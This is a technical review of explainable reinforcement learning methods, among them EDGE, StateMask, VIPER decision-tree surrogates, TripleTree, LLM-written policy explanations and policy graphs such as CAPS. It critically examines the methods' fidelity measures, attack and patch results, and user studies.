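Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, don't interfere with the agent while they build their explanation. They record more than 20,000 of its episodes and train a model to predict each episode's return, or simply whether the agent won. A neural network turns every time step into a list of numbers and summarises the episode as a whole. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, then converts time step $t$ into a single number $f_t$, taking account both of similar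 moments and of similar episodes. The prediction is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t f_t$$

The weight $w_t$ is the importance of time step $t$. The weights are the same for all episodes, except that in games that end in a win or a loss, each outcome has its own set. A high weight on step 140 therefore means that this step tends to matter in the game. To explain one episode, Guo and colleagues add the steps that correlate strongly with the high-weight steps. They also tried weights that vary by episode, but these had slightly lower fidelity.

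Fidelity here has nothing to do with how often two policies agree. Guo and colleagues take the longest unbroken stretch of important steps in an episode, replay the episode up to that point, force random actions during the stretch and then let the agent finish. If the stretch has length $l$ in an episode of $T$ steps and the return changes by $d$, the score is

$$\log\frac{l}{T} - \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

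where $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change. A low score is good, since it means that a short stretch had a large effect. EDGE did better than four types of rival explanation in all three of the main test games: Pong and two contests between simulated humanoid robots. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and in Kick-And-Defend, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper.

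### Four uses of the same time steps

The first use Guo and colleagues propose for EDGE is understanding the agent. In a Pong game that the agent wins, EDGE highlights the steps in which the agent hits the ball, and in a game that it loses, the last few steps, in which it misses. Guo and colleagues interpret this to mean that the agent loses when it is caught out of position. If so, the mistake came before the highlighted steps, when the agent moved to the wrong place. EDGE learns from recordings which steps predict the result, and missing the ball strongly predicts losing, whatever caused the miss.

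For the other three uses, they measured changes in the agent's win rate. To attack an agent, they found the 30 time steps that were most often critical in 2,000 wins and forced random actions at those steps in new games. To patch it, they replayed each lost game ten times with random actions at five consecutive critical steps. Whenever a replay turned the loss into a win, they stored its states and actions in a table, which the agent then consults before its own policy. The hardening test used a runner whose opponent had learned to throw it off by deliberately falling over. They hid the opponent from the runner at the critical steps. The changes, in percentage points, were:

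| Use | Game | EDGE | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Pong | −65.5 | −30.3 |
| Attack | You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.1 | −33.9 |
| Attack | Kick-And-Defend | −43.5 | −41.2 |
| Patch | Pong | +2.8 | +1.9 |
| Patch | You-Shall-Not-Pass | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Patch | Kick-And-Defend | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Harden | You-Shall-Not-Pass | +35.3 | +25.4 |

EDGE comes first or equal first in every row, but each figure averages only three runs. In the significance tests in the supplement to *EDGE*, it clearly beats its closest rival in three of the seven rows: the attack in Pong, and the patch and the hardening in You-Shall-Not-Pass. No rival in the hardening test hid the opponent at randomly chosen steps, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing the right moments and how much from seeing less of a distracting opponent.

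The ranking is far more useful for breaking agents than for repairing them. Breaking an agent only requires knowing when to interfere, because almost any wrong action will work. A repair also requires the right action, which EDGE doesn't supply, so the patch has to find one by trial and error. Larger tables didn't reliably help either. With 20 replays per lost game, the gain in Pong rose to 4.8 points, but with 30 it fell to 0.8. Guo and colleagues explain that the same state can occur in games the agent would have won, and the stored action may make it lose them.

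They also showed 30 people explanations of two agents, one well trained and the other overfitted to a single opponent. Of the 15 people who saw EDGE's explanations, 11 picked the well-trained agent, as did 10 of the 15 who saw highlighted features instead. The difference is far from significant, and since everyone saw some explanation, the study can't show whether either kind was better than none. All 30 then compared the two kinds, and 21 preferred EDGE for understanding why an agent had won or lost. The reported p-value of 0.008 leaves out the probability of exactly 21. Including it gives about 0.02, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. This result shows only which kind people preferred, since nobody checked whether they had correctly understood why the agent lost.

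EDGE also depends on what the recordings contain. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this limits its ability to judge states the agent has not visited. The same applies to the Deep State Identifier. In *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, Liu and colleagues (2023) train it to predict the return from video and to find the frames that the prediction depends on.

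### Learning where a random action does no harm

Three of EDGE's inventors were also involved in its successor. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, go back to interfering with the agent, but they learn where to interfere instead of drawing states at random. They train a second network, the mask, which looks at each state and decides whether the agent follows its policy or takes a random action. The mask's task is to leave the expected return $\eta$ unchanged:

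$$\min \bigl|\,\eta(\pi_{\text{mask}}) - \eta(\pi)\,\bigr|$$

Here $\pi$ is the original policy and $\pi_{\text{mask}}$ is the same policy with the mask's random actions. A state is more important the less likely the mask is to randomise the action there. In Pong, the agent's actions don't matter while the ball flies towards its opponent, so the mask randomises them then and keeps the agent's own actions when the ball comes back.

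A mask that never randomises a step solves this problem perfectly without explaining anything, so Cheng and colleagues add a bonus for randomising more steps. They set the bonus's weight to zero in five of their ten games, and report that the fidelity scores don't depend much on it. Because the objective uses an absolute value, training that simply raises the return when it is too low and lowers it when it is too high can swing back and forth without settling. They limit each update so that, in theory, the difference from the original return only shrinks.

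The absolute value is worth the trouble for anyone who wants to find an agent's faults. Suppose an agent loses a game because of one blunder. A random action at that moment would raise its return, so a mask trained only to keep the return high would replace the blunder and mark the state as unimportant. With the absolute difference, a gain counts as a change just as a loss does, so the mask has to keep the blunder and mark the state as critical. Cheng and colleagues tested the objective without the absolute value on poorly trained agents and found that its fidelity was lower.

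Across the ten games, the masked agent's return differed from the original's by 5.2% on average. The difference was zero in CartPole and 15% in DouDizhu, a Chinese card game. In every game, StateMask had higher fidelity than EDGE and two methods based on value estimates. It also produced the strongest attacks. Interfering with 10% of the steps cut the win rate by 85 points in Pong, against 63 for EDGE, and by 36 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass, against 2.6 for EDGE. The 2.6 is surprisingly low, because Guo and colleagues had reported a drop of 29 points in the same game with 20 steps out of a maximum of 200. Differences in the set-up may explain the gap, but EDGE's results seem to depend heavily on who runs it and how.

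When Cheng and colleagues tried to repair the agents by continuing their training from the critical steps, win rates rose modestly, by between 0.5 and 2.4 points in the four games in their main comparison. They also asked 41 people which explanation of Kick-And-Defend best matched their intuition. StateMask got 71% of the votes for a near-optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one. For a faulty agent, though, the explanation that matches people's intuition may not be the best one, since a fault may lie where nobody expects it.

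*RICE* (2024) uses an improved version of StateMask to choose states from which to resume training. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends StateMask to several agents that share what they learn about critical states. It reports that random actions at the states it selects reduce the reward in Pong and in a driving task by 15%, compared with 12% for StateMask and 13% for EDGE. The paper treats a larger drop as evidence that a method has found the critical states, but elsewhere it lists smaller drops among MAGIC-MASK's strengths. Larger and smaller drops can't both be advantages on the same test. The paper also uses "fidelity", a word that already has several meanings, for how similarly the agents behave when they share critical states.

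*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) objects that StateMask and RICE rely on a well-developed policy, which limits their use while an agent is still learning. Cheng and colleagues tested sub-optimal agents, but an agent near the start of training is a harder case. If it acts almost at random, replacing its actions with random ones changes very little, and no decision will look important.

### Important compared with what?

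The importance of a decision depends on the action that would replace it. When a car that has been driving straight reaches a bend, the decision to steer matters immediately if the default is "repeat the previous action", because the car would otherwise keep going straight. The same decision adds nothing if the default is "follow the lane", which would steer the car around the bend anyway.

Pouget and colleagues repeated many of their experiments with a random action as the default and found that this did not change their conclusions, though it changed some of the numbers a lot. To recover 90% of the original performance, the pruned policy had to follow the original on 61% of steps in CartPole instead of 22%, and on 96% in Pong instead of 42%. Three games that had reached 90% no longer did, but in Phoenix the random default worked better. The general finding that rankings beat chance still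 holds, but a statement such as "Pong depends on 42% of its steps" means little unless the default is also given.

StateMask always compares the agent's action with a random one, so the user doesn't have to choose an alternative, but the comparison still isn't neutral. On a motorway, a random turn of the steering wheel can be disastrous at any moment, so nearly every state would look critical, even on a straight road where holding the wheel still would be enough.

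### Decisions that matter together

Suppose a car slows down at two points before a sharp bend, and slowing at either is enough. If we replaced one decision at a time, neither would seem to matter. Pouget and colleagues replace random sets of decisions, which works better because some sets include both points. With a replacement probability of 0.2, both points get an Ochiai score of about 0.45, against 0.09 for a state that has no effect. But the ranking doesn't show that the car needs only one of them. StateMask can randomise the action at either point and keep the other without affecting the return, so which one it marks as critical may depend on chance during training.

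Decisions can also depend on each other in the opposite way. Pouget and colleagues found that restoring more of the original decisions sometimes made a pruned policy worse. A restored decision can send the agent along a new route where it still takes default actions and fails. These drops don't show in their reported curves because each point gives the best result with that share of decisions or fewer.

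Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in StateMask. If a random action would raise the return in one state and lower it by as much in another, the mask can randomise both actions and leave the total return unchanged. StateMask could then rate both a serious mistake and an excellent move as unimportant.

### Important decisions can be wrong

The corridor robot with the low discount factor goes left from cell 2 for the small treasure, but it would go right from cell 3. If the default action is "go right" and success means reaching the large treasure, every run in which the robot keeps its own decision in cell 2 fails, and every run with the default there succeeds. Cell 2 therefore gets an Ochiai score of 0, the lowest possible, and the robot's one fault ranks last, alongside the decisions that make no difference. The formulas that Pouget and colleagues printed treat the policy's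 own action as the suspected cause of failure, and they give cell 2 a score of 1 on the same runs. A developer should calculate both scores, the first to find the decisions worth keeping and the second to find those worth changing.

StateMask and EDGE's fidelity test measure the size of a change in the return but not its direction. Either would pick out cell 2 if a random action there altered the return, but would not show whether the robot had chosen well. Replacing the action and checking whether the return rises or falls would reveal this with little extra work.

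Saulières describes another method, HXP, which ranks the actions in one recorded sequence by how much they contributed to a chosen condition in its final state. If the condition is failure, the ranking points to the actions that led to it.

Critical states may also be a poor place to compare two policies. Pouget and colleagues compared a CartPole policy with a return of 200 to one with a return of 97, whose training they had stopped early. The two policies chose the same action in about 64% of all states, but in 80% of the states in the top 10% of the good policy's ranking. Pouget and colleagues suggest that training gets the most important decisions right first, so the remaining differences are mostly in lower-ranked states. A buyer who watched only the top-ranked states would therefore think the policies more alike than if they had watched random states, even though one policy's return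 is about twice the other's.

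## Decision trees and programs that imitate the policy

A ranking of decisions shows which ones to examine, but a neural network still makes them. A more ambitious approach copies the whole policy into a form that people can read. With a good copy, people could check that the agent is safe and fix a faulty line by hand, as programmers do with ordinary code. Saulières counts 34 works that build such surrogate policies, half of which use decision trees.

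### Growing a tree with VIPER

VIPER, a method by Bastani and colleagues, starts from a trained network that already performs well. The obvious way to copy the network, fitting a tree to recordings of it at work, doesn't prepare the tree for the states its own mistakes will lead to, because the recordings don't contain them. For example, if the network always keeps a car in the middle of its lane, its recordings don't show a tree that drifts to the verge how to get back.

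VIPER therefore works in rounds, an idea it takes from an earlier algorithm called DAgger:

1. Run the current tree and record the states it reaches. (The first round runs the network, since there is no tree yet.)
2. Look up the network's action in each of these states, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample from all the data, choosing states in proportion to a weight.
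4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten games each.

DAgger has no weights. VIPER weights each state by what the worst mistake there would cost, which is the expected return $V(s)$ minus the return after the worst action:

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

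If the weight is 0.1 in one state and 2 in another, the second is 20 times as likely to enter the sample, so a small tree first gets right the decisions where mistakes lose the most reward. If a network provides only action probabilities and no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability instead. This is a good substitute only if the probabilities are most uneven in the states where mistakes lose the most reward.

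The weights make the trees much smaller. To get a perfect score of 21 in Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (a node is either a question or a final action), while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, the figures were 127 and 3,459, so VIPER's tree had to be six times as large to gain the last point. But *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

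| Task | Nodes | Questions in the tree | Return of the tree | Return of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 15 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 384 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,878 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three returns are the maximum possible. In half-cheetah, where a simulated robot has to run, the tree's return was about 4% lower than the network's.

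### A fault in the copy

A decision tree divides the possible states into regions and takes the same action throughout each region, which makes it much easier to check by computer than a neural network. In a toy version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the agent never misses the ball. They only needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps, because the same argument then applies again. The ball moves in straight lines, so the claim reduces to a set of linear inequalities, and a program called Z3 can search for a starting position that violates them.

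Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The decision tree's perfect average score over 50 test games had not revealed this problem. Bastani and colleagues traced the miss to a region in which the tree took a clearly bad action, and they added a question at the top of the tree to select a safer action there. Z3 then confirmed that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also fixed the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

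Someone found a fault in the tree, understood it and fixed it by hand, which is what people hope readable policies will allow. However, the original network did not lose from that starting position, so the fault was only in the tree. A developer who used the tree to debug the network would have looked for a problem the network didn't have. The proof that the repaired tree never loses also doesn't apply to the network, which may have other faults that no one has found. The repair is useful only to someone who intends to use the tree in place of the network.

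In cart-pole, both the network and the tree had a perfect return, but neither was *stable*, meaning that neither reliably brought the pole to rest upright. A perfect return only required keeping the pole above a certain height. Bastani and colleagues had to copy a different controller, designed to be stable, before they could prove stability for a small region around the upright position. That proof uses an approximation of the cart's physics. A separate proof that the pole doesn't fall covers only the first ten steps.

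They also measured how far a state in Atari Pong could change before the tree changed its action. This took under three seconds per state. On a network trained for the same task, a specialised checking tool took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

### Programs and equations

Trees of this kind compare one feature at a time with a fixed number, which suits some policies badly. Suppose a paddle should move right whenever the ball is to its right, and both positions have 100 possible values. A program can express this in one line, "if ball > paddle, move right; otherwise move left". Because a tree can't compare the two positions directly, it has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase, and an exact copy needs at least 199 endpoints. With the ball's position minus the paddle's as an extra feature, the tree would need only one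 question, but someone has to think of adding that feature.

*Programmatic policies* are written as code, so they can include comparisons like this one, along with arithmetic and other instructions. PIRL, an early method, turns a network's policy into a program in a high-level language. Programs are harder to find than trees because a method that writes them has to search an enormous number of possible expressions, whereas VIPER can use a standard tree-fitting algorithm. Bastani and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the programs of the time did worse than networks even on cart-pole. Programs are still much rarer than trees. Saulières lists five works that use programs as surrogates and 17 that use trees.

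An equation is another compact form. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, derive equations from Shapley values, because credits for single states don't let a user predict the agent. Their method, later called SILVER, lists the credits of all features in each state as a *Shapley vector*:

$$\Phi_s = (\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_n)$$

The method then sorts the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions, finds points on the boundary between clusters, and maps these points back to the original states. A linear regression through them gives an equation that separates the states where the agent takes one action from those where it takes the other. Li and colleagues tested the method on two classic control tasks with three training algorithms. They report that the equations performed as well as the original policies, and more consistently.

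If the two actions are numbered −1 and 1, the efficiency axiom gives a reason for the clusters to match the actions. The credits in each state add up to the action taken there minus the average action, so the totals for the two actions always differ by 2. But this means the total only repeats the action, which running the policy would already show. The clustering also uses the whole vector of credits, so it can still put a state in the wrong group if the individual credits vary a lot.

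According to *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, it becomes unclear which action a boundary point belongs to when there are more than two actions, so the paper uses the original policy to label the points. *ReShap* goes further and fits its surrogate to every state the policy visits, with the policy's own actions as labels. It still calculates Shapley values to help people interpret the result, but it doesn't use them to build the surrogate. This makes the method ordinary imitation with an added explanation, which suggests that the Shapley values were contributing little to the surrogate.

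### One tree for action, return and movement

VIPER's tree predicts only actions. In *TripleTree*, Bewley and Lawry (2020) fit a single tree that predicts the agent's action, the return that follows, and the change in its state over the next step. They need only recordings of states, actions and rewards. They compute the returns from the rewards the agent received, so a faulty network's estimates can't distort them.

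Tree-fitting algorithms choose each question to make the two resulting groups as uniform as possible. They measure the lack of uniformity, or *impurity*, with a number $I$. For actions, $I$ is the chance that two random draws from the group have different actions. For returns, it is the variance, and for changes in state, it is the sum of the variances of all features, each put on a comparable scale. The quality $Q$ of a split is the amount by which it reduces the average impurity. TripleTree calculates $Q$ separately for action ($A$), value ($V$, the return) and derivative ($D$, the change in state), and combines them:

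$$Q^* = \theta_A\frac{Q^{(A)}}{I^{(A)}_{\text{root}}} + \theta_V\frac{Q^{(V)}}{I^{(V)}_{\text{root}}} + \theta_D\frac{Q^{(D)}}{I^{(D)}_{\text{root}}}$$

Dividing by the impurity of the complete data set puts the three on the same scale. The user sets the weights $\theta$.

Suppose a car's recordings cover four positions on a road equally often. The car brakes in the first position and accelerates in the other three. Its return is 0 from the first three positions and 8 from the fourth. If the tree may ask only one question, the possible splits have these scaled qualities:

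| Split | Action | Return |
|---|---|---|
| After position 1 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| After position 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After position 3 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

With more weight on the action, the tree splits after position 1. It then predicts every action correctly but doesn't show that the car does well only from position 4. With more weight on the return, it splits after position 3 and groups braking with accelerating. A second split would capture both differences here, but every extra split makes the tree harder to read. The weights make explicit whether a small tree should prioritize showing what the agent does, how well it is doing, or where it is heading.

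Bewley and Lawry measured the trade-off between fitting action, movement and return on a simulated road with a wall at each end, using four sets of rewards and trees of up to 200 endpoints. Each kind of error was lowest when the tree was fitted to that quantity alone. With equal weights, the errors for action and movement ended up almost as low but fell more slowly as the tree grew, and the gap was widest at around 50 to 100 endpoints. The error for the return stayed clearly higher, because the return often varied in regions where the car's action and movement did not.

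The purposes don't always compete. A tree fitted only to movement also predicted actions well, because the car's action was its acceleration, which is its change in speed. Bewley and Lawry tried 21 sets of weights and chose 0.2 for action, 0.6 for the return and 0.2 for movement, to keep the worst of the three errors low. They don't offer these weights as a general answer, because the best weights depend on what the tree is for.

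They then studied the highest-scoring policy in a public collection for LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft has to touch down in a landing zone. The tree had 450 endpoints and eight features, and they examined it through plots and simulated flights instead of reading it from top to bottom. The policy turned out to be asymmetric, although the task is symmetric. When the craft came in from the right, it took a wider route and occasionally missed the landing zone, and then had to shuffle along the ground into position. It also tended to overshoot when righting itself from a tilt to one side. A developer could not see these flaws from a high return, and they are a more useful lead than a tree of actions alone could provide. Bewley and Lawry did not look for the cause or repair the policy.

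### Putting a path into words

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also copies the policy into a tree, but the user never sees the tree. For each state it explains, the method extracts the *decision path*, the list of questions and answers leading to the action. A language model receives this path with a description of the task and some examples, and writes an explanation in plain English.

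Their main test was a search-and-rescue simulation in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed hand-written strategies, so the true reason for each move was known. Under one strategy, the agent deals with rubble and victims as soon as it finds them, while under another it explores every room first. In some situations, both strategies lead to the same move. When the agent was exploring first, the language model GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90% of these ambiguous cases if it was given the decision path. Given recorded states and actions instead, or no information about the agent's behaviour, it never identified the strategy, because it defaulted to the explanation that a rescue agent rescues first.

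The explanations were less reliable about the agent's immediate goal. In the ambiguous cases, they named the explorer's goal correctly 35% of the time. When the explorer was one step from its goal, they were correct 70% of the time, compared with 95% for explanations based on recordings. Each figure comes from only 20 explanations.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. With explanations based on the decision path, the odds of a correct prediction were:

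- 4 times as high as with no explanation
- 14 times as high as with explanations based on recordings
- 18 times as high as with the decision path itself, put into words by a fixed template.

Together, these ratios imply that people did worse with the last two kinds of explanation than with none. The path-based explanations did not differ significantly from those of a human expert, although 29 people are too few to show that the two are equally good.

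Participants showed no significant preference for path-based explanations over those based on recordings, even though the path-based ones helped them far more. In interviews, some participants said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but had liked it as much or more anyway, because it could be true of some other agent. Such an explanation is useless to a developer looking for a fault in this agent. Participants also marked the statements they believed were false, but their marks were not significantly related to which statements actually were false. So we can't rely on people to notice when the language model makes something up, and asking them which explanation they prefer is a poor way to find out which one is right.

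An explanation of this kind can be wrong because the tree differs from the agent or because the text differs from the tree. Zhang and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee the explanation matches how the agent really decides, but argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful, just as we get by with rough ideas of what other people or pets are thinking. That standard is reasonable for someone who has to work alongside a robot, but much less reassuring for someone who has to certify one.

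### Explain the network or replace it?

A readable copy that is good enough to explain a network might also be good enough to replace it. Cynthia Rudin has made this case for machine learning generally in a paper listed in *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022). As its title indicates, she argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Once a decision tree replaces the network as the agent, it describes the agent perfectly, and any proof about the tree or repair to it applies to the agent too.

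The usual reply is that readable policies perform worse. *ReShap* measured how much of the original return three kinds of surrogate kept. A decision tree was one. *Logistic regression* calculates a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest. *Linear regression* calculates a single weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest action number. DQN, PPO and A2C are the algorithms that trained the original agents:

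| Game and original agent | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

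The A2C agents in the other two games always took the same action, so any surrogate could copy them. Linear regression fails because action numbers are only labels. If it averages actions 6 and 8, it outputs 7, which may be a completely different move.

In most rows, at least one readable policy keeps nearly all of the return. For the DQN agent in LunarLander, logistic regression earned almost twice the return of the network it imitated. It is therefore the better policy for landing the spacecraft, but it would make the network seem far better than it is. The tree earned less than half the network's return, so it would make the network seem far worse. Yet the tree had higher fidelity than logistic regression, 78% against 73%, much as in the example of the 100 states. *ReShap* accordingly uses return as its main measure and fidelity as a secondary one.

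Readable policies can also be learned without copying a network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) argues that a copied tree performs badly when no tree closely matches the network, and proposes learning the tree directly, with neural networks as an aid during training. Earlier attempts at direct learning were weak. In the comparison by Bastani and colleagues, one such method reached a return of only 104 out of 200 on cart-pole after 200,000 practice runs. More recently, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that policies built from sums of simple rules match or exceed DQN, A2C and PPO in seven classic environments.

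These results limit when a surrogate is useful. If a readable surrogate performs as well as the network, there is little reason to keep the network. If it performs much worse, there is reason to keep the network, but the two must differ in decisions that matter, so the surrogate is a poor guide to the network's strengths and faults. A surrogate is still useful when someone else owns the agent and replacing it isn't an option.

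The case for replacing the policy depends on people being able to read its replacement, which is doubtful for large trees. Working out one action in VIPER's Pong tree takes at most 16 questions, but the whole tree contains 384, and the half-cheetah tree contains nearly 5,000. Zhang and colleagues found with their template that even a single path can be hard to use.

The features also need to mean something. In LunarLander they are physical quantities such as speed and angle. In Ms. Pac-Man, *ReShap* uses a network to condense the screen into 16 numbers, and its tree branches on conditions such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. *ReShap* acknowledges that these features have no clear meaning and leaves the problem to future work. Its study asked 50 people to work out the tree's action in four Ms. Pac-Man states and compared their answers with the tree's output. A participant could get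 all four right without knowing what any feature stands for or how the agent plays.

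## Graphs that group states and show where the agent goes next

A *policy graph* shows where the agent's actions lead, unlike a tree such as VIPER's, which only gives the action in each state. Each node is a group of similar states, and each arrow is a move the agent makes between groups, labeled with its probability. A reader can follow the arrows to see the agent's usual route or to spot a loop where it gets stuck.

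### When two states count as alike

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, call their version an Abstract Policy Graph. Ideally, it would group two states if the agent, starting from either one, has about the same probability of taking each action now and at every later step. Checking this would require working out the agent's future from every state, so they instead group states in which the agent takes the same action and has a similar expected return.

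Their method needs the policy, its estimates of the expected return and a record of moves, which may come from training:

1. Discard any move in which the current policy would act differently, and sort the rest by action.
2. Within each group, score every yes-or-no feature of the state by how strongly it affects the expected return.
3. Find the highest score in any group and split that group by that feature. Repeat until no score exceeds a threshold.
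4. Count the moves from each group that end in each other group. These shares are the probabilities on the arrows.

The score in step 2 is

$$|I_f| = |q_1 - q_0|\,\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

where $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the average expected returns with and without the feature, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of states with and without it.

Suppose a warehouse robot makes ten deliveries. Each takes four moves driving empty to a shelf, two moves loading a parcel and four moves driving to the exit, and every move costs 1. Of the 80 recorded driving moves, half are with a parcel, with an average expected return of −2.5, and half are without one, with an average of −8.5. Carrying a parcel therefore scores 6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 3. If the warehouse lights make no difference to the return, they score 0. With a threshold of 1, the method splits the driving moves by parcel and ignores the lights:

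| Group | Action | Where the move leads |
|---|---|---|
| Driving empty | drive | driving empty 75%, loading 25% |
| Loading | load | loading 50%, driving loaded 50% |
| Driving loaded | drive | driving loaded 75%, delivered 25% |

To explain a single action, one looks up the state's group and lists the features that define it. The arrows show what is likely to happen next. For a loaded robot, the explanation is that it is driving with a parcel, the lights are irrelevant, and it will either keep driving or deliver. The method lists the parcel because it affects the return. This does not mean that the robot drives *because* it has a parcel, since it also drives without one.

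The percentages are based on the assumption that the next group depends only on the current one. According to the graph, the robot has a 25% chance of delivering on its first loaded move, but it always needs four. Topin and Veloso tested this assumption on a made-up task in which an agent builds an item from parts. When the outcomes of actions were certain, the graph always predicted later actions correctly. When outcomes depended partly on chance, its accuracy fell steadily the further ahead it predicted.

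The method also classified features as relevant or irrelevant with over 93% accuracy from records of only 10% of the states. The graphs stayed small even as the number of states rose to about a billion. But Topin and Veloso calculated all the policies and expected returns exactly, so these tests don't show how well the grouping works when an agent's estimates are wrong.

### Labels and forced actions

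The nodes of an Abstract Policy Graph are labelled only with numbers. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) introduces CAPS, a method that gives nodes readable labels. Users first supply simple statements about the task, such as "on the left slope" or "moving right slowly". The method records fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and groups the states with a clustering algorithm. It chooses the number of groups by weighing accuracy against the size of the graph. A statement is included in a group's label if it is true of more than a set share of the group's states.

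CAPS marks as critical the 10% of groups in which the policy is most certain of its action. These are not necessarily the states where the action most affects the return, because a policy can be certain of a bad action or of one that hardly matters. In each critical group, CAPS forces the agent to take a different action and then lets it continue. This *counterfactual* shows how many steps the agent would then need and how likely it would be to fail.

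Liu and colleagues tested the graphs on people with Mountain Car, a task in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to build up speed by rolling back and forth. They showed 163 online workers one of three hand-picked scenes. The workers had to find the matching group in a graph and then, after learning the correct group, name the car's next action. Different workers saw a CAPS graph, an unlabelled Abstract Policy Graph, an older kind of graph that illustrates its groups with pictures, or no graph:

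| Explanation | People | Correct group | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Abstract Policy Graph | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Graph with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

According to the paper's abstract, people interpreted the agent accurately 80% of the time with CAPS, compared with 10% for the next best method. The figures in the paper's results are 70% and 16%, which is still a large difference. Without a graph, people were right 3% of the time, whereas guessing among the car's three actions would be right about a third of the time. This suggests that intuition was misleading in the scenes tested, and CAPS might have a smaller advantage in ordinary scenes.

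In a second study, students rated their confidence in understanding an agent, studied its CAPS graph, asked up to three "what if" questions and rated their confidence again. The abstract reports that 68.2% became more confident, but this figure doesn't appear in the results either:

| Task | People | More confident | Less confident | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 44 | 47.7% | 18.2% | 34.1% |
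| Gridworld | 51 | 29.4% | 19.6% | 51.0% |

The study had no group that saw the graph without asking questions, so it is unclear whether the counterfactuals caused even these changes. Before asking any questions, 98% of the students in Mountain Car and 96% in Gridworld correctly named the agent's action in a given state. That left little room for improvement, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the counterfactuals helped people understand anything else.

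### An agent that follows the graph

A graph can be easy to read and still misdescribe the policy. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) checked for this in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* by turning the graph into a surrogate policy. In each state, the surrogate looks up the matching node and takes the action that the original agent took most often there.

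They used CartPole and described its states with ten statements from earlier work, such as "the pole is falling left". The graph-following agent usually failed. Climent and colleagues concluded that the statements couldn't express something the original had learned, namely that a leaning pole can be stable while the cart is moving. They added two statements for this, and the new agent did almost as well as the original. (As printed, the additions apply only when the pole's velocity is exactly zero, which would almost never happen. The version they ran was probably less strict.)

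Across 105 trained agents, the original agents kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.65% of runs, and the graph-following agents did so in 78.16%. When each action was chosen at random from either the original agent or the graph-following one, the success rate was 72.95%. When random actions replaced those from the graph-following agent, it was 5.54%.

The two agents still behaved differently, with a correlation of only 0.26 between their cart movements from the same starting positions. Climent and colleagues accept that the graph gives a rough account of the general strategy and may not explain a particular run. Their test is most useful when the graph-following agent fails, because failure shows that the description of the states lacks something the policy depends on. If the agent succeeds, the test shows only that the graph contains a good policy, which may not be the original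 one.

### Grouping by destination

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) puts two states in the same group, called a *meta-state*, if the policy is likely to lead from one to the other. It ignores the action when forming these groups. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a route with two steps of 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72. Taking the negative logarithm of each probability turns the multiplication into addition, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the most likely route between any two states.

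Within each meta-state, the method then selects *strategic states*, which lie on many of the likely routes out of the group and are far from one another. In a grid of four rooms connected by doors, the strategic states are the doors and the meta-states match the rooms almost exactly, even though the method had no map of the rooms. VIPER groups states by action, and its groups are scattered across the same grid. "Head for the door" is much easier to remember than a list of the squares where the agent goes up or left.

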